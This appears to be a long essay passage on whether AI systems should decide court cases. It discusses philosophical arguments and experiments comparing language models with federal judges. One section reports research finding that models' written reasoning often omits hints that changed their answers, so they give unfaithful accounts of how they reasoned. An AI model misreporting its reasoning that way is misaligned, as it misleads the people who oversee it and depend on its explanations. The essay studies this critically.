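The American law professor Eugene Volokh thinks it would be enough for an AI judge to write persuasive opinions. He deliberately does not require the opinion to explain how the AI reached its result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that reasons that could support a ruling are different from the basis on which someone made it. A clever onlooker could write a sound opinion supporting a ruling that someone had based on the position of the planets.

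He adds that in hard cases, where the law would support more than one outcome, an outcome is right partly because a defensible procedure produced it, and he thinks a procedure that weighs reasons is easier to defend than one that predicts text. A human judge could reconsider each AI ruling from scratch, but then the AI's ruling would be redundant. This argument is persuasive for hard cases. It is weaker in easy ones, such as when Tom signed a contract, received the money and has no defence, because any decent procedure would tell him to pay.

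Another objection is that a human judge's rulings come from neurons, which contain no norms either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that neurons should be compared with a computer's circuits, and the judge's reasoning with an algorithm's statistical process. He adds that an algorithm can be reduced to the activity of its circuits, but human reasoning cannot be reduced to that of neurons.

This is his weakest answer, because it assumes a position on the disputed question of whether a trained network's activity can amount to reasoning. He supposes for the sake of argument that machines understand the meaning of their judgments, and says his argument is compatible with their being conscious, but insists that their rulings would still be based on correlation. If a machine did follow an argument from a rule to a verdict, it is hard to see why the rule would not be part of the basis for the verdict.

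Human judges may also be wrong about their own motives, or have none that would justify the ruling. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that this would discredit human courts without justifying machine ones, and that people can usually tell much better outcomes from much worse ones. He finds juries harder to deal with because they give no reasons, deliberate in secret, and may have members who vote the same way for different reasons. His first possible answer is that juries decide questions of fact, for which correlations may be good enough, though this would let an AI sit on a jury. His second is that each juror has reasons even if the verdict as a whole has none. If neither answer works, he would limit his argument to trials without juries.

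Some people hope that AI judges would clear the courts' backlogs, but he replies that governments chose to underfund the courts and could choose otherwise. This criticism of governments is fair, but it does little to help someone whose hearing is two years away.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a related argument in 2015 against weapons that choose their own targets. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, they hold that deploying such weapons would be wrong even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as humans do, because the weapons cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death.

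Purves and his colleagues imagine a racist who enlists because he wants to kill people of another race, but who obeys every order and shoots only legitimate targets. Many people would not want him in the army, even though his conduct is faultless. An autonomous weapon has no hatred, so it is more like a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by moral considerations. They think this is a strong reason not to use such weapons, but one that other considerations could outweigh, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

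*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers are likely, but not certain, to act for the right reasons, and that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to troops who might. This reply is weaker for courts, because a system without prejudiced motives can still learn a prejudiced pattern from past rulings and repeat it.

Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, extend the discussion from weapons to decisions about distributing benefits and burdens. Motives seem to matter less there. If an official approves a valid benefit claim quickly because he wants to go home, the claimant has no complaint. A defendant whom a racist judge convicts correctly does have a complaint, but much of it seems to be that she would have convicted him on weaker evidence too. If so, he is objecting less to her motives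 than to what her verdict depended on. One can test what a machine's verdict depends on without first settling whether the machine has motives.

Davis (2019), in *Artificial Wisdom?*, offers a version that such tests would not settle. He suggests, as the beginning of an argument, that law requires moral judgment, that moral judgment may require a first-person perspective, and that AI may be unable to have one. Unlike Ebrahimi Afrouzi, he makes a machine's fitness to judge depend on whether it has experiences, which nobody knows how to establish.

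### Moral perception in court

Some philosophers of law think that before judges reason, they need to perceive well. Janna van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, builds on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. Moral perception is seeing other people, usually without effort, as beings with rich inner lives who matter. A parent uses it when they feel their child shiver and wrap the child up. People sometimes fail at it, for example when they assume an autistic person's gestures are meaningless, but they can improve with practice.

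Van Grunsven argues that modern law aims to help people improve. It emerged partly because revulsion at state torture changed how people thought the state should treat human bodies. Laws such as the Americans with Disabilities Act bring people with disabilities into workplaces where others will meet them. In court, a judge who meets a defendant may notice something that the general rule leaves out.

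AI threatens this, in her view, because it needs quantifiable data, and much of what matters about a person can't be quantified. She also worries about stagnation, because human judges change their minds, retire and are replaced by a new generation, whereas a system trained on past rulings keeps applying old ways of seeing people. Even if a human makes the final decision, judges may defer to the system and law schools may stop teaching the skill.

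She acknowledges that judges often fail to see people clearly, citing a finding that employers won 92% of cases in the first ten years of the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Dutch judges upheld the childcare repayments even though they had parents in front of them. Her argument gives a reason to keep human encounters in the legal system, but it is weaker as proof that each encounter helps the person concerned. It also has little bearing on appeals, which judges often decide from documents.

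Her point about quantifiable data, like Solove and Matsumi's, fits COMPAS better than it fits language models. The point about stagnation applies to both. A court could update its model, but somebody would have to decide which new moral views to include. Judges now make such changes gradually, case by case, in opinions that others can dispute.

### Whether AI only correlates

The best-known argument that computers understand nothing is the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shape, copies out the reply the book gives and passes it back. His answers are so good that the people outside think he is fluent, but he understands none of them. A computer program also handles symbols by their form, so Searle concluded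 that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

A common reply is that the man is only one component, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still understand nothing. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi says his argument does not depend on who is right. He would grant that the monster understands every word it writes, but he denies that Tom's promise to repay could be the monster's basis for ruling against Tom.

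Researchers can now partly trace which internal activity a model's output depends on. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it supplied "Austin". They found internal activity that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had worked out the state as a step towards the answer, rather than relying only on an association between "Dallas" and "Austin".

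This does not refute the second premise, because that Dallas is in Texas is a fact, not a norm. But it does show that the word "correlation" is ambiguous. A model learns from statistical patterns in data, but what it learns may be a way of carrying out steps of reasoning. A child who learns addition from examples also learns from patterns, yet we would not say she is only correlating when she later adds two numbers she has never seen together. To establish the second premise, Ebrahimi Afrouzi would have to show that no model could learn to apply a norm in a similar way.

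The same research gives a reason to distrust what models write about themselves. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. Internally, one process had estimated the total while another worked out its last digit. The model's answer was right and the method it described was valid, but it had not used that method.

Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Written reasoning may be more reliable on harder tasks. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to disguise their reasoning on problems they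 couldn't solve without writing out the steps.

These results all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and later models may differ. The results suggest that a model can do some reasoning internally while giving an inaccurate account of it. An opinion that reads well is therefore weak evidence about how the model reached its verdict.

### An appeal put to judges, students and a language model

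Experiments with legal cases provide more direct evidence, because researchers can change one fact and see whether the ruling changes. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students.

The appeal was closely based on a real one at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding and abetting atrocities by supporting the army that committed them. The main legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

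The experimenters varied the precedent and the defendant. Some participants received an earlier ruling that specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction. The rest received a ruling that it was necessary, which favoured reversing it. The defendant was either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Under the design, only the precedent was legally relevant.

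GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for it, so it worked from its own summaries of them. The table gives the percentage of rulings that upheld the conviction, calculated from Posner and Saran's results.

| Defendant and precedent | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remorseful; precedent favours upholding | 100% | 40% | 91% |
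| Remorseful; precedent favours reversing | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unremorseful; precedent favours upholding | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Unremorseful; precedent favours reversing | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o upheld the conviction 98% of the time when precedent favoured doing so and 76% when it did not, and the defendant's attitude made no significant difference. The human judges upheld the unremorseful defendant's conviction 93% of the time and the remorseful defendant's 56%, and precedent made no significant difference. They upheld the remorseful defendant's conviction more often when precedent favoured reversing it, which Posner and Saran think may be due to the small number of judges. The two defendants also differed in nationality, so the judges' leniency could reflect sympathy for remorse, a preference between Croats and Serbs, or both.

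None of the judges' written explanations mentioned sympathy. They discussed precedent and the statute, as legal opinions normally do. In three cases a judge's explanation supported the opposite ruling from the one the judge had given, which never happened with GPT-4o. The judges had only an hour, so haste may explain these mismatches. But the failure to mention sympathy resembles what Ebrahimi Afrouzi fears from machines, a respectable justification attached to a decision that partly depended on something else.

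Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should account for this. It then often acknowledged the remorseful man's work for reconciliation but treated it as irrelevant to his guilt. When they told it to act as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges should consider morality and policy as well as rules, it used morality and policy to defend the same ruling.

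Only one change of instructions made the defendant's character affect GPT-4o's decisions. When it acted as a legal scholar assessing the trial court, it became more likely to endorse the conviction of the remorseful man than of the other, the reverse of the judges' pattern. Its explanations did not mention sympathy either.

Posner and Saran repeated the original experiment with newer models and different settings. In 12 of 14 repetitions, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Meta's Llama 4 Scout followed precedent but was also influenced by sympathy. Posner and Saran suggest that newer models may notice subtle details that GPT-4o's summaries had removed. That explanation is doubtful, because the details about the defendant were in the agreed facts and the parties' briefs, which GPT-4o had received in full.

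### A car accident and a cap on damages

War crimes appeals are rare, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) turned to a more ordinary dispute that Klerman and Spamann had put to 61 federal judges. A woman was badly hurt in a car that her friend was driving. A court put her non-economic losses, including pain and suffering, at $750,000. Kansas law would cap that award at $250,000, while Nebraska law would not cap it.

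The judge had to decide whether to apply the law of the state where both friends lived or the law of the state where the accident happened. Some participants decided the case under Wyoming's fixed rule, which applies the law of the place of the accident. Others decided it under South Dakota's rule, which applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where the friends lived. They also varied which friend was more sympathetic.

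The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, close to chance. GPT-5 did so in all 200 of its runs, as did Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o scored 90%. Sympathy did not significantly affect the judges or any of the models. Posner and Saran reviewed GPT-5's opinions and found them clear and accurate. Leading models can read a case file, identify the governing rule, distinguish the precedents and apply the rule to the facts. On this task, they did so more consistently than federal judges working under a 50-minute limit.

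The most instructive failure came from an older model, GPT-4.1, which applied the law of the friends' home state every time, whatever the local rule was. It was therefore right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. Anyone who saw only its South Dakota rulings would have taken it for a perfect judge, even though it reached those verdicts without responding to the reason they were right.

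GPT-5's verdict, by contrast, changed whenever the governing rule required it to. This doesn't prove that GPT-5 grasped the rule, because the syntax monster's output would also change if the judge it was imitating followed the rule. But GPT-5 was clearly not imitating these judges, who departed from the law almost half the time. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that when an AI system "decides" a case, it is really predicting what humans would regard as correct. Posner and Saran tested something close to this in the war crimes case by asking GPT-4o to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold in every version, but its own rulings varied with the precedent, so it was evidently doing something different when told to decide.

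A defender of Ebrahimi Afrouzi could say that GPT-5 was predicting the answer in an ideal textbook. That may be so, but the case was invented, so no textbook contained its answer. To predict it, a model would have to work out what the rule implies for these facts, which is hard to distinguish from applying the rule. The second premise is plausible for COMPAS, which adds up weighted factors, and for GPT-4.1 in the South Dakota cases. But his argument requires the premise to hold for every data-driven system, including future ones, and nobody has shown that it does.

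### Fidelity to the law or failure to understand

Remorse may have had no effect on GPT-4o's decisions because the model followed the law faithfully, or because it missed something the judges saw. Posner and Saran lean towards thinking the model was the worse judge. They argue that it decided like the students, and that few people think students are better judges than professionals.

That argument is too quick, because experienced judges can be better overall and still be worse at ignoring an irrelevant fact, just as experienced drivers may check their mirrors less than learners do. Remorse usually matters to how severely a court should punish someone, but this appeal was about whether the man was guilty. As Posner and Saran note, a judge might treat remorse as evidence of what the man had intended at the time of the crimes. Unless it is used that way, someone who understood the reasons would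 set remorse aside, as GPT-4o did.

A system that understood nothing about remorse would also ignore it, so the experiment cannot show whether the model understands remorse. Researchers could ask the same model to sentence both men. If it gave the remorseful man a shorter sentence but still treated remorse as irrelevant to guilt, it would be recognizing which decision remorse bears on. If it ignored remorse in both decisions, its adherence to the law when deciding guilt would look more like a failure to understand remorse.

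The damages case gives more support to the judges. They applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%, and they avoided it more under South Dakota's flexible standard than under Wyoming's fixed rule. The cap would have left a badly injured woman with a third of the compensation the court had assessed. Perhaps some judges thought this unjust and used whatever discretion the law gave them to avoid it. Posner and Saran doubt that all the South Dakota departures were errors, because judges applying that state's standard must also consider where the accident happened. If they are right, GPT-5's perfect score partly measures its agreement with the experimenters' reading of the law.

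This kind of mercy would have hurt the driver, who would have had to pay roughly half of the uncapped award himself. Under the Wyoming rule, he was entitled to rely on the cap if the accident happened in Kansas. A judge who understood everyone's situation might still apply the cap and write that the legislature should reconsider it. In most cases, neither the judges nor GPT-5 mentioned how the cap would affect the woman.

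Agreement with human judges is also a poor test of understanding. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from several models with those from human judges, and found that every model was closer to the judges' average than the judges were. It concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately. But anyone who copied the average from a printed table would score perfectly on that measure without reading any case files. Consistency still matters, since defendants with similar cases should not get very different sentences, but a system can be consistent without responding to reasons at all.

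### Whether a valid written justification is enough

If a model did respond to normative reasons, Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection would fail completely, because he requires only that some normative element be part of the basis for a ruling. The argument about acting for the right reasons would be much weaker, though some philosophers would say that acting for a reason also requires beliefs or attitudes that no machine has. Davis's argument would still apply until someone showed that a machine could have a first-person perspective. Van Grunsven's would still partly apply, because a defendant could go through a whole trial without another person looking at him. The model also might not meet the separate requirement of role-reversibility, that whoever judges could also be in the judged person's position.

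The worth of a written justification is harder to assess if the model does not respond to the reasons in it. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* points out that much work on legal AI assumes an AI could reasonably replace a judge if it produced the same outcomes with the same justifications. That assumption treats outcomes and justifications as everything a court produces.

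Suppose the coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes has a language model write to each runner he drops, explaining truthfully that her times were too slow for the team. That is a valid reason to drop a slow runner, and she may be satisfied with it. But if she proves that someone timed her wrongly, the coach will still leave her out, because her times never affected his choice. The model will then write her another letter with a different valid-sounding reason, and disproving that one won't get her a place either.

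When a judge's ruling rests on something other than the stated reasons, the written opinion can mislead people even if every sentence in it is true. Losing parties appeal against the stated reasons, lawyers use them to advise their next clients, and higher courts send cases back when they are wrong. These practices all assume that different reasons would have led to a different ruling. A reviewer could correct the problem by deciding the case again on the stated reasons, but only for people who appealed.

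So a valid written justification is not enough by itself, though people may not need a judge that fully understands the case. It may be enough that the stated reasons control the result, and a court or agency could test for that before using a model. It could take thousands of invented files, remove the fact that the model's opinion relied on, and check that the ruling changed. It could also alter facts the opinion never mentioned, such as the claimant's nationality or manner, and check that the ruling stayed the same. GPT-4.1 would have failed the first test in the damages case. The federal judges in the war crimes appeal would probably have failed the second, since as a group they were harsher on the man who had mocked the tribunal and none of them wrote that the mockery counted against him.

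## Proposals for a right to a human decision

Several legal scholars and philosophers think people would have a right to a human decision even if a court ran such tests and found that an AI system's stated reasons control its rulings and that it rules better than human judges. Their arguments concern what a judge is and her relationship to the person she judges, so they expect the arguments to hold even if machines perform perfectly.

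In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas (2023) distinguishes three duties the right could impose: to let people opt out of an automated procedure, to let them appeal from it to a human, and not to use it on them at all, whatever they would prefer. He sees a legal beginning for the right in Article 22 of the GDPR and in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document from the Biden White House that would let people opt out in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate". Bhorat's *The Right To Be Free From Automation* proposes a broader right that would also protect people's work and their ability to know who or what produced the things they read and watch.

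Arguments for a right to a human decision support different duties depending on whom the machine's decision wrongs. If it wrongs only the person judged, she can presumably waive her complaint, and an opt-out or an appeal protects her well enough. If it wrongs the public, her consent is not enough, and a ban makes more sense.

Two imagined judges help to separate the arguments. Daniel has pleaded guilty to stealing from his employer. He had a violent childhood, and since his arrest he has confessed everything and begun to repay the money. The AI judge understands him in every sense. It has the facts right, responds to the reasons for and against prison, and appreciates what a sentence would mean to him. But nobody can punish it and nothing can harm it. The human judge is a citizen who could stand trial herself. She signs her rulings, a higher court can overturn them, and she can lose her post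 for misconduct. But she is indifferent to Daniel, reads his file only because she has to, and doesn't pay attention when he speaks. Both judges would give him the same lawful two-year sentence.

### Role-reversibility

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend human judges on the basis of democratic equality. They set aside the familiar defence that human judges notice disastrous errors which machines miss, which they find plausible for now but expect to weaken as the technology improves. In a democracy, they argue, the people who make decisions should also be exposed to the effects of such decisions, so that the participants' roles "could always be inverted". The woman who sentences Daniel lives under the same law of theft, and another judge could one day sentence her. When judges and defendants can change places, citizens convict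 one another under rules they share, rather than being convicted as subjects by a ruler.

Their main example is the criminal jury. Jurors return to ordinary life after the trial, and any of them could later be a defendant. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this explains some core features of the jury and is among the best reasons to keep it, though they do not say that juries arose for this reason. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors review recent scholarship, takes them to be saying that some robotic judging should not occur. A ban fits their argument better than an opt-out, because the equality they want to protect belongs to everyone and a defendant who prefers the machine cannot waive it.

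On this view, the indifferent judge may sentence Daniel but the AI judge may not, however well it understands him. This is uncomfortable, because all she gives him is her place in the same legal order. Something similar happened at Cigna, where doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the files, even though they were presumably insured patients themselves.

The condition is also hard to apply because some human judges fail it. A citizen who hears deportation cases cannot be deported, and a juvenile court judge can no longer be tried as a child. A defender can loosen the condition and say that the citizen might have been born abroad and that the judge was once a child. The AI judge would still fail, since it could not have been born anywhere. But the argument would then depend on sharing a human life rather than on being exposed to the decision.

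Role-reversibility is also little help to the widow who lost her rent claim. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson write about those who exercise judgment, and the program that compared her savings with the limit exercised none. The legislators who set the limit did exercise judgment, but few of them will ever be subject to it, because few will need help with their rent.

### Whether role-reversibility is a means or an end

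Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that a democracy needs role-reversibility while its judges are human. But he regards it as a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and thinks AI judges might achieve those ends in another way, in which case a democracy might no longer need it. More generally, he argues that forms and purposes that have always gone together may stop doing so when a new technology changes the circumstances, so people have to examine them separately.

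When two children share a cake, one cuts and the other chooses, because the one who cuts would otherwise keep the bigger slice. If an adult who dislikes cake does the cutting, the children lose nothing by dropping the rule. Similarly, one purpose of making judges subject to the law is to discourage them from reading it harshly when only other people will suffer. An AI judge with nothing to gain or lose has no such temptation.

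A ministry that wanted to look tough could adjust an AI judge towards longer sentences, and its officials would have little reason to expect that the system would ever judge them. To restrain them, a democracy would need something like role-reversibility for the people who run the system, or strict public control over changes to it.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could also argue that role-reversibility is valuable in itself. If citizens govern themselves partly by judging one another, a machine cannot do it for them, just as one person cannot exercise for another. This is their best answer, and it is strongest for juries. It is weaker for Daniel. Like most convicted defendants in the United States, he pleaded guilty, so he would face a professional judge and no jury. His fellow citizens would take part in his sentence only through the laws they voted for and the officials they elected, and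 they could do the same if the legislature appointed an AI judge and kept the power to remove it.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi defends AI judges against this objection but has his own, which he illustrated with the syntax monster. He objects that AI judges do not base their rulings on normative reasons.

### Mercy

*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), published the same day as that reply, argues that role-reversibility also encourages mercy, because a judge who knows that she could have been the defendant will show it more readily. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez hold that a humane legal system depends on mercy and that mercy could not be automated "even in principle". They therefore think there is a duty to leave some judgment to humans even if machines produce better results by every measure.

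UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes a lecture Brennan-Marquez gave on the same theme in February 2026. According to the summary, justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it, so the merciful side of judging will be "far harder to automate". This is more cautious than the earlier claim because it predicts an engineering difficulty rather than asserting that automation is impossible.

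Even the weaker claim needs more support. Programmers would surely fail if they had to write every condition for mercy as a rule, but a language model learns from examples, and nobody has to state the rule behind them. If a model that recommends leniency cannot show mercy, the reason must be something other than the lack of a complete rule.

Much of what people want from a merciful official is also not mercy in this sense. Aristotle, whom Henderson and Brennan-Marquez discuss, thought that a good judge corrects a law when its general wording fits a case badly. An exception for the widow's funeral money would be such a correction, as was the 2019 ruling that let Dutch officials consider proportionality before reclaiming a family's childcare benefit. Relief in these cases was not mercy because the people had not deserved the loss. A machine that responded to the purposes of rules could in principle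 notice such cases, but it or its supervisors would need legal power to act on them.

Daniel's case is different because he did steal. Suppose he deserves three years, but a judge shows mercy and gives him two because of his childhood and repentance. Tasioulas thinks people often misunderstand this kind of mercy. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, has pictured an AI judge as "fixed and remorseless, an infernal machine" that would not respond to pleas for mercy. Tasioulas replies that there are reasons for mercy, rooted in charitable concern for the offender's welfare, and that it is not especially difficult to codify. He accepts that a programmed judge could produce suitably merciful sentences.

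In his view, those sentences would still mean something different. A human judge who takes a year off Daniel's sentence can express the thought that she might have done the same in his circumstances. The AI judge cannot do so sincerely, because it does not share the human condition that the thought presupposes.

This seems right, but it covers only part of what Daniel stands to gain. Either judge would give him the extra year of freedom. If an AI judge would give him two years and a human would give him three, the meaning of the human's sentence would have to be worth a year of his life for him to choose it. The indifferent judge doesn't offer him that meaning. If she takes off a year because her colleagues usually do, her ruling expresses no fellow feeling, even though she is human. So mercy is a reason to want a judge who feels it, which a human judge may not.

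Judges also sympathise with some defendants more than others. A judge may find it easier to imagine herself in the place of a defendant who went to a school like hers. Such sympathy may also explain the judges' leniency towards the remorseful man in the war crimes experiment. When a sympathetic defendant's sentence is cut by a year, a less appealing one with the same record still serves the full term, and he may reasonably ask what he did to deserve the extra year.

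### Answerability and solidarity

Tasioulas takes seriously the arguments that AI judges could be quicker and more consistent than human judges, with rulings at least as good, but he replies that people should care about the process as well as the outcome. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about a doctor who keeps persuading his patient while he treats him. The speakers agree that he is a better doctor than one who only issues orders, even if both can cure.

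Tasioulas values a process that includes the right kind of explanation, one that justifies a ruling by the law and the facts. He describes Lex Machina, a system that predicts the results of American patent cases from data on more than 100,000 earlier ones, including the names of the judges and law firms. Its predictions are more accurate than those of patent lawyers, but its method gives a losing party no reason why she should have lost. The AI judge in Daniel's case would not have this defect, because it responds to reasons. It is also the one of the two imagined judges that resembles Plato's persuasive doctor.

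His other two considerations are answerability and solidarity. He regards punishment as a form of respect, since courts punish only those they consider responsible for their actions, not small children or animals. He suggests that the fullest form of this respect requires a sentencer who can also take responsibility. A human judge freely commits to upholding the law and answers directly for how she applies it, but he argues that an AI system cannot make such a commitment. The system's designers and the officials who adopted it bear some responsibility, but he calls it "distal and diffuse".

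People who call a decision-maker accountable may mean that she has to explain and defend her decision, and correct it if the defence fails, or that she will be penalised if she decides badly. The AI judge could explain, defend and correct its decision for Daniel, perhaps more patiently than the human judge. It could not be penalised, but human judges seldom are either. In many countries the law protects judges from lawsuits over their rulings, and a successful appeal cancels the ruling without penalising the judge. A legislature could allow appeals against an AI judge's rulings too, and could withdraw the system if it performed badly.

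Having a person sign a decision does not guarantee real accountability. In a 2019 report for the Council of Europe, which Susienka quotes, the legal scholar Karen Yeung warned that people who supervise automated systems may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for outcomes they only partly controlled, as a car's crumple zone takes the impact of a crash. A judge who signed whatever the AI judge proposed would be legally accountable, and Daniel could complain about her by name, but she would be the wrong person to ask why he was going to prison.

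Tasioulas uses "solidarity" to mean that the judge and the judged both have rational natures and both get to exercise them. Citizens can work out from public law how officials will treat them, and officials decide by applying the same law. He holds that this has value independent of whether the ruling is right, though the value shrinks, and may disappear, if the courts constantly misapply the law or the law itself is grossly unjust. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* interview, he says the point would stand even if AI systems decided better, which he calls "a massive 'if'". That possibility has since become more plausible, at least for applying settled rules to a written file, as GPT-5 did in the damages experiment.

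Tasioulas's appeal to rational natures may not exclude the AI judge. The judge follows Daniel's argument, applies the law he could have read for himself and answers his questions. If that amounts to a rational nature, they have the solidarity Tasioulas describes. If it doesn't, Tasioulas has to say what is missing, and his remarks on mercy suggest that it would be a shared human condition rather than reason.

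He does not claim the right for every decision, and mentions traffic lights as a case that may be too trivial. He thinks the right is strongest where a decision seriously affects someone's rights or interests and requires balancing different values, so that reasonable people could disagree. Daniel's sentence meets both conditions, but the widow's claim meets only the first, because there were no competing values to balance.

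### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka takes the idea of a right to a human decision partly from Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, but she gives a different explanation of why denying someone a human decision is wrong. She argues that a person facing life imprisonment, or an insurer's refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it will do to his particular life. The decision-maker must bear the moral weight of the decision by endorsing it as her own, for this person, and facing its consequences. An official who reports what a system concluded has not done this, even if the conclusion is correct and she reports it kindly. Susienka thinks the failure is worst where a role already creates duties, as between doctor and patient or judge and defendant.

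This goes beyond accountability, which people usually demand after a mistake. In Susienka's view, somebody must bear responsibility even for a correct decision. If nobody does, or if so many people share the responsibility that none of them feels it, the person affected does not receive recognition respect.

She argues that outsourcing such decisions also degrades the people who outsource them. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1937 that democracy needs everyone to take part in forming the values they live by, and that it decays when people no longer feel "effective responsibility". She also cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who thinks that in a free society every statement of what the law requires raises the question of whether to obey it. Software could refuse a thousand claims like the widow's without anyone at the agency asking whether the savings limit should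 cover funeral money, a question that a caseworker who had to refuse her in person might begin to ask.

Tamez and Symons, who write about AI in the courts, make this second claim easier to defend by distinguishing a judge's dignity as a human being from the dignity of her office. She cannot lose the first, but the second depends on the office's role and standing and can diminish. If she only signs what a machine produces, she remains everyone's equal, but people may have less reason to respect the office. Bhorat adds that people learn to make good decisions by making decisions, so if a society automates moral and political choices, fewer people will be able to make them well.

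Part of Susienka's argument is that AI cannot recognise Daniel as a moral equal because it has no self-consciousness or emotion, is either disembodied or embodied differently from humans, and does not share the vulnerability from which compassion can grow. She sees no reason to expect more autonomous AI agents to acquire these capacities. If she is right, a machine could never understand Daniel as fully as the imagined AI judge does, because it would have no experience of fear to draw on. People do understand losses they have not suffered. A childless judge, for example, can grasp a parent's grief, though she probably draws on losses of her own.

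These claims are about machines, and future machines could prove them wrong. Susienka adds that even if an AI could bear the moral weight, it would still be an open question whether humans should hand this responsibility to something that "lacks the relational obligations that we bear to one another". She doesn't fully answer that question. Many of the obligations she has in mind come with a role. A doctor owes a stranger special care once he becomes her patient, and a judge's duties begin with her appointment. If roles create duties, an AI judge capable of having duties might acquire them in the same way. To exclude it, Susienka would have to show that only a fellow human or a fellow citizen can fill the role. Her argument from Dewey comes closest to showing this, because it concerns what citizens owe one another for the things done in their name.

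The indifferent judge is harder to defend under this argument than under any of the others. Susienka writes that a life-changing decision about someone else "ought not leave us cold", but this judge doesn't care about the decision she is making. A right to a human decision would entitle Daniel to a decision by this judge, but not to the recognition that was the reason for the right. Law can require a reviewer to read the file and give her the power to change the result, as the European and Californian rules on human involvement do, but it can't require her to care.

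Susienka could answer that the indifferent judge withholds something she owes Daniel, so he can blame her and ask her to do better. Nobody can sensibly blame a machine for lacking compassion it could not have. This difference is real, but it only affects whom Daniel can blame and does not get him any more attention.

She does not want a ban. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option in an imperfect world, and that people should be able to choose an AI judge. Someone from a group that the courts have long treated unfairly might well prefer one. She would let public debate set the boundaries, which she expects to protect decisions about liberty, health and personal relationships.

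### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq concludes that there is no general justification for a right to a human decision, although Susienka names him alongside Tasioulas as an advocate of one. Huq considers four possible grounds for the right and deals mainly with decisions that governments make in large numbers.

The simplest reason for a right to a human decision is accuracy. If human officials made fewer mistakes than machines across the whole population, people would have a reason to insist on them. But the same reason favours machines where they make fewer mistakes, as they do for many predictions.

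Huq then considers a person's interests in taking part in the decision and in hearing the reasons for it. The widow wanted to explain what her savings were for. That is a strong objection to the program that refused her, which had no way to accept an explanation, but it would be a much weaker objection to a system that could read her letter and respond to it. On the interest in hearing reasons, Huq stresses that human minds are opaque too.

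The next possibility is that the state acts badly when it decides without proper reasons or without individual consideration. Huq's reply about individual consideration, discussed earlier with Loomis, is that human judges also generalise.

Finally, machine decisions might harm people other than their subjects. Susienka, for example, fears that citizens will lose their sense of responsibility. Such harms may be serious, but an individual right is a poor remedy because each person can decline to use it, and the harm to everyone else then continues. A legislature that feared this effect would do better to limit how much a court or agency may automate.

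Huq also doubts that the contrast between human and machine decisions is as sharp as the right requires. People choose the data, design the system and decide where to use it, so they are always involved to some extent, and he thinks the dispute is really about "the timing, and not the sheer fact" of their involvement. This is a useful correction, but timing can matter a great deal, because only someone who comes in after the machine has decided can consider circumstances its designers failed to foresee. Huq himself describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light when one conscientious person looked into the result. Her case supports a right to have someone check the result, which is much weaker than a right to have a human make the decision.

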